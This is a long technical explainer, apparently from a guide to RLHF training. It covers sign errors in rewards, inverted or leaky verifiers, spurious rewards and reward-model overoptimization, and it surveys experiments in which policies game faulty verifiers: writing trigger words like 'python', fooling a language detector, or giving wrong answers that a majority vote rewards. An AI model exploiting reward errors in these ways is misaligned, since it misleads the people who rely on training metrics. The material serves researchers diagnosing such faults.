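The power series of K is built from the *cumulants* of the score, which are numbers that describe the shape of its distribution. The first is the mean μ and the second is the variance σ². The third, κ₃, measures how lopsided the distribution is, and it is zero for a symmetric one. Substituting the series gives

KL = λ²σ²/2 + λ³κ₃/3 + …

mean score = μ + λσ² + λ²κ₃/2 + …

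Reversing the sign of λ reverses the leading change in the mean score, which is proportional to λ, but doesn't affect the leading term of the KL, which is proportional to λ squared.

If the scores under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero, so the symmetry is exact. With β = 1/3, the two optimal policies compare as follows.

| | Correct sign (λ = 3) | Inverted sign (λ = −3) |
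|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference | 4.5 nats | 4.5 nats |
| Mean raw score | +3 | −3 |
| Mean score the optimiser sees | +3 | +3 |
| Penalised reward the optimiser sees | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The KL of 4.5 nats falls inside the range of 2 to 5 that Lambert gives for a healthy run. KL from the reference is the same whether a policy makes the best responses much more likely or the worst ones, just as picking the worst of 16 samples gives the same KL as picking the best.

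Real scores are rarely symmetric, so the two KL values will usually differ somewhat. With λ at ±1, a variance of 1 and a κ₃ of 0.3, the first two terms give 0.6 nats for the correct sign and 0.4 for the inverted one. Someone who had already trained the same model with a correct reward might notice this gap. A first run has no baseline for comparison, and changing the random seed alone can shift the final KL.

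The symmetry also appears early in training, before either run reaches its optimum. The first update on the negated score changes every weight by the same amount as an update on the original score, but in the opposite direction. KL depends on the square of that change when it is near its minimum, so the two runs' KL values should be nearly the same at the start and separate only as the runs begin to produce different kinds of text.

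When a controller holds KL at a target, any difference that lopsided scores would cause in the KL curve shows up in β instead, which settles at a slightly different value. The 2019 sentiment runs used such a controller, with a target of 10 nats. If the faulty run did too, its KL curve would have climbed to 10 and stayed there like the others. In the idealised case of normally distributed scores, the best policy at 10 nats has a mean score about 4.5 standard deviations above the reference's, and its inverted counterpart is about 4.5 below, so the two raw score curves would have ended about 9 standard deviations apart.

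### Where the sign error sits

Every training program of this kind contains at least one deliberate minus sign, because optimisers minimise a loss but the aim is to maximise a reward. Lambert marks it with a comment in the simplest version of the training code. If someone drops the sign or adds another, the program still runs. Whether the score curve shows the error depends on whether the program logs the score before or after the point where the error occurs.

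If someone swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns in the preference data, the best reward model for the swapped data is the correct one multiplied by −1, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The training loss looks the same, and so does accuracy on held-out pairs if they come from the same swapped file. Reinforcement learning then optimises the wrong reward, but the score still rises, KL grows at a normal pace, and the penalised reward meets Hugging Face's criterion that it "should keep going up".

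TRL's `objective/scores` records what the reward model returns, so if a later line of code flips the sign, this curve falls as the optimiser trains the model towards lower scores. A steady fall from the first steps is a strong sign of such an error, since a broken optimiser would more often leave the curve flat or erratic.

The table shows how each curve should behave for the main places where a sign error can occur. "Normal" means a gradual rise, or a flat line at the target if there is a controller.

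| Where the error sits | Raw score | KL | Penalised reward | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped preference labels | rises | normal | rises | fluent, bad |
| Reward model's output, score logged after the error | rises | normal | rises | fluent, bad |
| Reward model's output, score logged before the error | falls | normal | rises | fluent, bad |
| Sign of the advantage, KL penalty in the loss (GRPO) | falls | normal if β is above zero | not logged in TRL | fluent, bad |
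| Sign of the advantage, KL penalty in the reward (PPO) | probably falls | runs away | falls steeply | gibberish |
| Sign of the KL penalty in the reward | erratic | runs away | rises steeply | gibberish |
| Score inverted and KL flipped twice, as probably in 2019 | falls if logged at the reward model | normal | depends on where it is logged | fluent, bad |

The two rows on the advantage describe the same sign error in different algorithms. In PPO the advantages already include the KL penalty, so negating them reverses both the score and the penalty, and the policy is rewarded for drifting. In GRPO the KL term is separate, so negating the advantages leaves the penalty working, and the result is fluent bad text. Negating the whole GRPO loss would reverse both terms and produce gibberish, as in PPO. With β at zero, TRL's default for GRPO, there is no penalty to keep the text fluent and no KL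 curve, so the falling score is the only one of the two signals left.

If only the KL penalty has the wrong sign, the penalised reward misleads in a different way. The program adds β times the KL instead of subtracting it, so the curve climbs faster and faster as the text becomes incoherent. Someone who followed only the advice about `objective/rlhf_reward` would conclude that training was going exceptionally well.

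Most of the other standard checks do not depend on the sign of the reward. Lambert's debugging list for PPO covers the share of updates clipped, the mean and spread of the advantages, the value network's loss, and KL. Swapped labels would leave all four looking normal, since the training loop is correctly optimising the score it receives. Negating the advantages leaves their mean near zero and their spread unchanged. The policy loss does not reveal the sign either. In GRPO, it starts near zero on fresh samples with either sign, because the advantages within each group average zero.

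The ratio of new to old probabilities (`val/ratio`) can also move far from 1.0 if the stray minus sign comes after PPO's clipping step and the program takes several updates per batch. The formula then clips on the wrong side, so nothing limits movement in the direction that training now pushes the policy. A sign error inside the clipping formula leaves the limit intact and doesn't disturb the ratio in this way.

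Sign errors can also arise without a bug, when a program adjusts the score for something other than quality. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) counted how often GR³, a method that adjusts rewards for response length, flipped the sign of an advantage in stored training responses. It flipped 5.1% of advantages when the scores came from a trained reward model, 11.5% when a language model acted as judge, and 18.6% when a judge followed a written rubric. When the researchers reduced the same scores to pass or fail, the rates fell below 1%, probably because responses of nearly equal quality no longer had slightly different scores that a length adjustment could reorder. Most advantages keep their sign even in the worst case, so the average quality score could easily keep rising while training penalizes some of the better responses.

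### Inverted verifiers

A verifier is inverted if it passes a larger share of wrong responses than of right ones, even if it judges many individual responses correctly. The *Youden index*, J, measures this as the verifier's true positive rate (TPR, the share of right responses it passes) minus its false positive rate (FPR, the share of wrong responses it passes). J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong responses equally often, and −1 for one that is always mistaken.

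Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO changes a policy when the verifier makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. A right response earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them is J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, s, which makes the gap in average advantage J/s. The policy gradient multiplies this gap by p(1 − p) to give the change in the log odds of a wrong answer, and turning log odds back into a probability multiplies by p(1 − p) again. The result is

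dp/dt = −η (J/s) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is below zero, they take over, and at exactly zero the policy has no systematic tendency either way. The equation describes one prompt, with small updates and enough samples to average out chance. Allowing for several kinds of right and wrong answer only adds another positive factor, and for small updates PPO-style clipping doesn't change the direction.

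Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They sampled eight responses to each of 10,239 training problems with unit tests, and randomly changed the tests' verdicts to produce the target error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
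|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of every change fits the equation, and the small gain at J = 0 could be chance. The equation also explains the difference between the two settings with J = 0.3. At the model's starting accuracy, s is much smaller for the verifier that never passes a wrong program, so J/s is about 2.3 times larger and learning should be faster at first.

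The speed of the collapse fits much less well. With a J of −0.1, J/s has a magnitude of about 0.2, while for a perfect verifier it is never less than 2. The slightly inverted verifier should have changed the policy at least about ten times more slowly, yet accuracy fell further in the same number of steps than it rose with the perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues point out that the training software gives zero reward to responses that exceed the length limit. As the model got worse and its responses possibly longer, this would have added false negatives and lowered J further. They also measured accuracy on the model's single most likely output, which can switch from right to wrong after a small shift in probability. The experiment is good evidence that a negative J is harmful but weak evidence of how fast the harm should appear, and it included no verifier that was mostly or entirely inverted.

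For these runs Rad and colleagues report validation accuracy and no reward curve, and they trained with β at zero. But their equations imply what the reward curve would do. The mean reward on a prompt is

q = TPR − Jp,

so it changes at a rate of −J times dp/dt, which is

dq/dt = η (J²/s) p²(1 − p)².

J now appears squared, so the logged reward rises whether the verifier is informative or inverted. GRPO trains the model to increase its reward, and when J is negative, the model does this by giving more wrong answers.

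This example compares a perfect verifier with a completely inverted one, for a model that starts with 30% accuracy and is trained to the end.

| | Perfect verifier (J = 1) | Inverted verifier (J = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logged reward | 0.30 → 1.0 | 0.70 → 1.0 |
| True accuracy | 30% → 100% | 30% → 0% |
| Smallest possible final KL | 1.20 nats | 0.36 nats |

Both reward curves rise smoothly to the same ceiling. The last row follows from how often the reference model already gave the favoured answers. If it was right 30% of the time, a policy that gives only right answers must be at least −log 0.3 nats from it, and one that gives only wrong answers at least −log 0.7 nats. On hard problems, an inverted verifier may therefore produce a lower KL than a correct one, because the policy has to change less to give only wrong answers. The order reverses on problems that the model usually gets right.

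Actual KL values would be higher than these minimums with either verifier. Rad and colleagues show that training concentrates on whichever kind of right answer was most common at the start when J is positive, and on whichever kind of wrong answer was most common at the start when J is negative. The output becomes less varied in both cases, so a fall in entropy doesn't distinguish them.

A KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't make it easier to see. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, any positive β keeps p from reaching 0 or 1, and training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference. When β is large, the distance from the reference's error rate is proportional to J/β, so a perfect verifier and a completely inverted one would move the policy equally far in opposite directions, restoring the symmetry of the normal example.

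Training against a slightly inverted verifier barely changes the mean reward. In the experiment with a J of −0.1, the mean reward should have risen from about 0.587 to 0.600 as accuracy fell from 12.8% to almost nothing, if the error rates stayed fixed and accuracy on the training problems was similar. The mean reward for a batch of 16 problems with eight responses each has a standard error of about 0.04, three times the size of the whole rise. On a dashboard, the model would therefore appear not to be learning, even though it was getting worse.

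### The starting level

In the example with 30% accuracy, the only clear difference between the two reward curves is where they begin. Before the first update, the expected reward is

q₀ = FPR + J × (starting accuracy).

With a perfect verifier, the reward curve starts at the model's accuracy, and with a completely inverted one it starts at one minus that accuracy. Comparing the starting reward with the accuracy takes little work, but someone has to know the accuracy from another source, such as a published benchmark score or a few dozen responses marked by hand. The check works best on hard problems. If a model can solve only 2% of a problem set, an inverted verifier gives a starting reward of 0.98, which should look far too high to anyone who has tried the problems. At 50% accuracy, both curves start at the same level, so the check can't distinguish the two verifiers.

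The starting reward has to be measured before training changes the policy, and one batch may not be enough. Responses to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so with 16 problems the standard error can be as large as 0.11, which is small enough to tell 0.30 from 0.70 but not 0.45 from 0.55. Scoring a few hundred problems with the untrained model gives a better estimate than the first point on the curve, especially if the dashboard smooths its curves.

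If a verifier is wrong only some of the time, the starting reward does not show whether J is positive or negative. Suppose the model's accuracy is 30% and the first reading is 0.44. The verifier could be passing every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.8, or 30% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.2. The reward would eventually rise towards 1.0 in the first case and level off at 0.50 in the second, but a plateau at 0.50 could also mean that the remaining problems are too hard. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early, which requires responses already known to be right or wrong.

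Reward models are harder to check this way because their zero point is arbitrary and many teams reset it. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the 2019 code, explain that the program samples responses from the reference model, measures the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and uses these to calculate a multiplier and an offset. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, it multiplies every score by 0.25 and subtracts 0.5. A reward model with the opposite sign would have a mean of −2, so the program would multiply by 0.25 and add 0.5. In both cases the average score starts at zero, which removes any clue the starting level might have given. The multiplier is always positive, so rescaling never corrects an inverted score.

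Setting the zero point by human-written examples, as Huang and colleagues did in their later summarisation project, preserves some information about the reward's sign. If the starting model writes worse summaries than people do, a correct reward model should score it below zero and an inverted one above. This holds only if the labellers preferred the human-written summaries. In the 2019 project, labellers shown a human-written summary and the first three sentences of the source text chose the three sentences 89% of the time. A reward model that had learned their preferences correctly could give a model that mostly copies a score well above zero, so a positive starting score would not show that the sign was wrong.

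## Would a partly wrong reward show up?

Most faulty rewards are right most of the time. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because its key contains "1/2", or a short test suite may pass a program with a bug. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the policy can find outputs the verifier misjudges and keep producing them.

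Their survey builds on a distinction between random and systematic reward errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else, such as the particular problem or a word in the response. Only some systematic errors give the policy an easy way to earn reward.

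### Random errors

Random errors compress the reward curve. The verifier's error rates stay fixed, so the mean reward equals the false positive rate plus J times the accuracy, where J is the Youden index from the previous section.

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The answers are easy to check, so the researchers could add errors to a perfect verifier and still track true accuracy. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table gives OLMo's accuracy on new problems after training, along with the reward levels that the formula implies. Before training, its accuracy was 16.2%.

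| Verifier | Accuracy after training | Implied reward, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| makes no errors | 93.5% | 0.16 → 0.94 |
| passes 20% of wrong answers | 89.7% | 0.33 → 0.92 |
| passes 50% of wrong answers | 87.4% | 0.58 → 0.94 |
| rejects 20% of right answers | 89.2% | 0.13 → 0.71 |
| rejects 50% of right answers | 80.0% | 0.08 → 0.40 |

Reward and accuracy rise with every verifier. But training with the verifier that passes half of all wrong answers ends at the same reward as training with the perfect one, and the resulting model is 6 points less accurate. With the verifier that rejects half of all right answers, reward levels off at 0.40, so the model would appear to be struggling even though it solves 80% of the problems. Random verifier errors lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

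Some models tolerate wrong rewards much better than others. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. In another study they survey, by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

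### Wrong answer keys

A mistake in an answer key affects the same problem every time. Rahman, Shen and colleagues studied such mistakes in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) by running GRPO on seven combinations of model and subject. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles. The training sets usually had 2,048 problems, which the model could solve sometimes but not always.

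To corrupt the key, they picked a fraction of the problems at random, from zero to 90% (and up to 100% in some Qwen runs). They sampled 96 responses to each of these problems and replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer. On a corrupted problem, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative on those problems, even if it is 1 on the rest.

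With up to 30% of the answer key wrong, most combinations of model and task did about as well on held-out tests as with a correct key. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key wrong. Llama got worse in mathematics and science once half the key was wrong, as did Qwen on the puzzles.

In most settings, more corruption lowered the reward curve throughout training. For Llama on mathematics, however, the curves were nearly identical at every level of corruption, even though held-out accuracy was worse at 50% corruption and above. In that setting, the reward curve alone would not have shown that most of the answer key was wrong.

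The lower curves in the other settings are also easy to misread. With 70% of the answers in the key wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 0.30, while one that had memorised the key would score 1.0. A low reward could therefore mean that the model was learning mathematics rather than memorising the key. Memorising was feasible because a run of 496 steps, with 64 problems per step, goes through the 2,048 problems about 15 times. A team with a single run would also have no curve from a clean key for comparison, and hard problems lower the reward just as a faulty key does.

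Rahman and colleagues propose watching how long the reward takes to *saturate*, which they define as reaching 99% of its highest value in the run. They measured this in training runs with correct answers and only eight problems. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 before saturating at 55 steps, and then improved no further. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Combinations that saturated sooner in these clean runs also tended to be less robust to a corrupted answer key. A language model used as a judge found that Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, which fits the idea that it was memorising them.

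Training the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked examples with full reasoning, made it saturate later and do better on held-out tests, even with 70% of the answer key wrong. The same model trained on final solutions without the reasoning did worse.

This makes saturation time a plausible sign that a model is prone to memorising, but it doesn't show whether the reward is wrong, since Llama saturated early with a fully correct key. Saturation time also depends on the highest reward in the whole run, so nobody can calculate it with certainty during training. Rahman and colleagues advise stopping when the reward has levelled off and held-out performance is flat, which requires a measurement besides the reward.

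### Leaky tests

Test suites for code often pass wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Five runs earned reward for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and five for passing the roughly 105 tests per task in an extended version, MBPP+. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang scored every model on held-out tasks with the extended tests.

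Training reward was 8.37 points higher in the runs with the leaky tests than in the other runs. On held-out tasks, their models scored only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher). Both sets of runs improved on the starting model by about 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks. The leaky tests inflated the level of the reward curve but had little or no effect on what the model learned.

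The inflation hardly grew either. Of the programs that earned reward from the leaky tests, 14.5% failed the extended tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth. Part of the 8.37 points comes from correct programs that the extended tests wrongly rejected. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives in the main experiment and found that about 48% were in fact incorrect programs.

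One reason the policy didn't learn to exploit the gaps is that the wrong programs had little in common. On the task that leaked most, all 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Also, when a correct program and a wrong one both pass in the same group, GRPO gives them equal credit, so it doesn't favour the wrong one. But in about 12% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. A stronger model might exploit this more, and Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and these run lengths.

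### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The worst results come from mistakes with a simple trigger. In another set of runs on the same sums, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier whose only mistake was to pass any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", Qwen's pass@1 (the share of problems it solves with a single response) fell from 20.6% before training to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct verifier. OLMo ended at 2.0%. When the word was "Certainly", the models improved but stopped improving early, at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo.

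When the trigger was "python", the models wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output, while with "Certainly" they put the word at the start and then solved the problem normally.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, under the correct verifier, of the responses that contained it before training. A positive value means that responses with the trigger were better than average. The researchers then trained OLMo with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, including these four.

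| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | to repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | to use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | to solve the problem without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | to use the phrase in correct working |

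A common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers ruins the model. If the phrase is rarer, the model tends to stop using it before it can become common, because right answers earn reward more often. Phrases that tend to appear in good answers become more common as those answers do, and accuracy then levels off.

Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that passed answers close to the right one, and within about 50 steps it was passing nearly every wrong answer. Learning leveled off once the reward reached its ceiling, because when every response in a group scores 1, all the advantages are zero and the policy has nothing left to learn from. With a tolerance of 10%, Qwen ended at 69.2% accuracy and OLMo at 54.3%.

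These runs would look excellent on a dashboard. A policy that uses the trigger in every response gets a reward of 1.0, while a policy that never uses it and has 90% accuracy gets 0.9. The model ruined by "python" probably had one of the highest reward curves in the experiment. An unusually quick rise to the maximum is suspicious, but an easy problem set produces the same shape.

Measuring the verifier's error rate before training would not have helped much. At first, only about 13% of responses contained the trigger "reason step by", so J would have been roughly 0.87. The rule that learning goes in the right direction when J is positive assumes fixed error rates, but here the false positive rate rises as the policy learns the trigger. Restricting the verifier to near-misses on one side of the right answer halved the range it accepted and lowered the initial error rate, but made the final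 model worse.

The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it too, probably because a right answer always earned more reward.

False negatives usually do less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid them. A verifier that rejected every answer in English gave almost no reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repeated words, and both improved at arithmetic. Their reward curves would have started near zero and risen late, a warning sign of a faulty verifier even though the training eventually worked.

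Some rewards contain triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which a language model served as the verifier, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Rahman and colleagues used no answer key and rewarded responses for agreeing with the majority of the model's own responses. After 846 steps on science problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model would work out the right answer, such as 68.4 grams of sugar, and then give 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. The responses all agreed, so each earned the full reward.

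### Errors that help

Some mistakes in a reward can speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive this from the way a policy's probabilities change during training. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable score, which sets its probability relative to the others. That score grows at a rate equal to

(probability of the response) × (its advantage).

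Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of giving a mediocre response worth 0.5 points and a 1% chance of giving an excellent one worth 1 point, and all other responses are worth nothing. The mean reward is 0.16. The mediocre response grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, about 12 times faster than the excellent one, which grows at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. The policy moves towards the mediocre response, and the excellent one becomes rarer still. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall this way for arbitrarily long.

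Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre response 0 points. The mean reward drops to 0.01, and only the excellent response has a positive advantage, so the policy moves towards it from the start. The mean reward would stay near zero for longer but eventually approach 1, whereas under the accurate reward it would rise quickly from 0.16 and flatten near 0.5. Someone comparing the two curves early in training would probably choose the run with the accurate reward, even though it ends up with the worse policy.

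The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with language models, Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can hold training back when the starting model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They also show that a reward error barely matters if it affects only responses the starting policy almost never gives, which fits the Instruct model that never wrote "python". But this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so a long run could still reach such an error.

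The researchers adjusted the usual accuracy measure for reward models to give more weight to errors that are harmful according to their theory. The new measures typically predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Benchmark gains from random rewards

Held-out accuracy is an unreliable check on a reward because it can rise even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 set by a coin flip averages 0.5 whatever the policy does, so the reward curve in such a run stays flat apart from noise while the benchmark score climbs.

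J is zero for a random reward, so the analysis in the previous section predicts no systematic change in accuracy. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gain.

- **Clipping.** *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 per batch, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore restrains rare behaviour more than common behaviour, and random updates strengthen the model's habits. One of Qwen's habits, reasoning in the style of computer code, happens to help with mathematics.
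- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2026) that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that an accurate model gives few wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes. They found gains outside contaminated settings. They also found that clipping makes the output less varied, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy.
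- **A weak baseline.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argue that many reported gains look large because the untrained model was tested badly. A follow-up post by Shao and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports this. A meaningless prompt improved the same Qwen model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training.

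A newer experiment suggests that contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. The arithmetic problems were synthetic, so the model could not have memorised them. One version came from the end of general pretraining and solved 2.5% of the problems. The other had been trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text and solved 13.5%.

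Mao and colleagues then trained both versions on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each source of responses. When trained on the earlier version's responses, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on the later version's responses, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. The number of mistakes rewarded by chance was the same for both versions, so the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation* can't explain the gap by itself. Something about the later version made it respond better to the same training.

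These gains are erratic. In a separate test with fresh responses, the later version gained 26.8 points on average, but only because four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that later stage, the average effect ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to use knowledge it already has, but acknowledge that it may only be learning to produce answers more reliably.

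A rise in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound, particularly for a Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains in the original experiment largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A comparison run with random rewards would better show how much of a gain comes from the reward.

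### Few of these studies recorded KL

The experiments in this section provide much more evidence about the reward curve than about KL. Zhang set the KL coefficient to zero and loaded no reference model, so there was no KL to log. Rahman and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, but none of their figures shows KL. Egashira and colleagues tracked the verifier's reward, the true reward and both error rates, but did not report KL. They used TRL, which does not log KL for GRPO by default. Mao and colleagues' main results cover only accuracy.

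Without KL measurements, the best guide is the smallest KL that each change would require. OLMo wrote "reason step by" in 12.8% of its responses before training. Writing it every time would require a KL from the reference of at least −log 0.128, or 2.1 nats. Raising accuracy on the same problems from 16.2% to 93.5%, as the correct verifier did, requires at least 1.5 nats. Real values would be higher in both cases, and a model that repeats its prompt for pages might have a much higher KL. But the minimum for ruining the model is only slightly larger than for teaching it arithmetic, and a KL of 3 nats would be compatible with either.

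Memorising a faulty answer key may require just as little KL divergence, because the wrong answers Rahman and colleagues put in it were the model's own most common ones.

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what future studies should report. The list includes the verifier's error rates at the start and end of training, and a true reward alongside the logged one, but not KL.

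## Why can reward keep rising while quality falls?

Researchers planted most of the faults described in the last section, but a reward model trained on human preferences has unintended faults because it has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. Even if these faults are small on average, they can mislead training. At first the policy improves as its score rises, but eventually it gets worse while the score keeps climbing. This is *overoptimization*, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

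Overoptimization differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning reward, but the reward no longer matches what people want. Testing the policy on new prompts therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the reward model used in training also does the scoring.

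### Selecting for the score also selects for its errors

Suppose the score of a response is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In best-of-n sampling, the response with the highest score may be good, overrated by the reward model, or both. Because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, each makes up half of the winning score on average.

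| Responses drawn | Average winning score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In general, the share of the gain in score that reflects a real improvement in quality equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If the error had half the standard deviation of quality, 80% of the gain would be real. Reinforcement learning selects in much the same way, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely regardless of why they scored well.

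An error in the reward scores matters only if it changes how responses rank. Adding the same constant to every score therefore does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

In the example with independent errors, the score exaggerates the improvement, but quality never falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula and point out that true quality would always rise with the score if independent errors were the only problem. Errors with much heavier tails than a normal distribution can break this rule. Quality did fall in their experiments, and they attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow as the policy changes.

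### Errors grow as the policy leaves the data

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses that the reference policy wrote. As training moves the policy away from the reference, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit.

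Let s be the length of an answer, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and suppose that its true quality is s − 0.1s². Nearly all reference answers have s between −2 and 2. Over that range, a straight line with a slope of 1 accounts for 98% of the variation in quality, so a reward model could reasonably learn to give each answer a score of s.

If s is normally distributed, the best policy for this score under a KL penalty shifts the average length to m and leaves the spread unchanged. That policy's KL from the reference is m²/2. The average score rises by m, but average quality changes by m − 0.1m².

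| Average length m | KL in nats | Change in score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +2 | +1.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 8 | 32 | +8 | +1.6 |
| 10 | 50 | +10 | 0 |

Quality peaks when the average answer is five standard deviations longer than it was before training. The reference policy would write an answer that long about once in 3.5 million attempts. The people who compared its responses therefore almost certainly never saw one, and the reward model was accurate on all the data anyone could have tested it on.

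According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a reward error does most harm in a single update when it flips the sign of a response's advantage, because training then changes the response's probability in the wrong direction. In the length example, this starts to happen regularly at around m = 5. The longer answers in a group still get positive advantages, although they are now worse than the shorter ones.

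### The gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization requires precise estimates of true quality at many points in many runs, which would take a huge number of human ratings. Instead of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model by OpenAI, and treated them as the truth. When comparing two responses, they always counted the one that this *gold* reward model scored higher as the preferred one.

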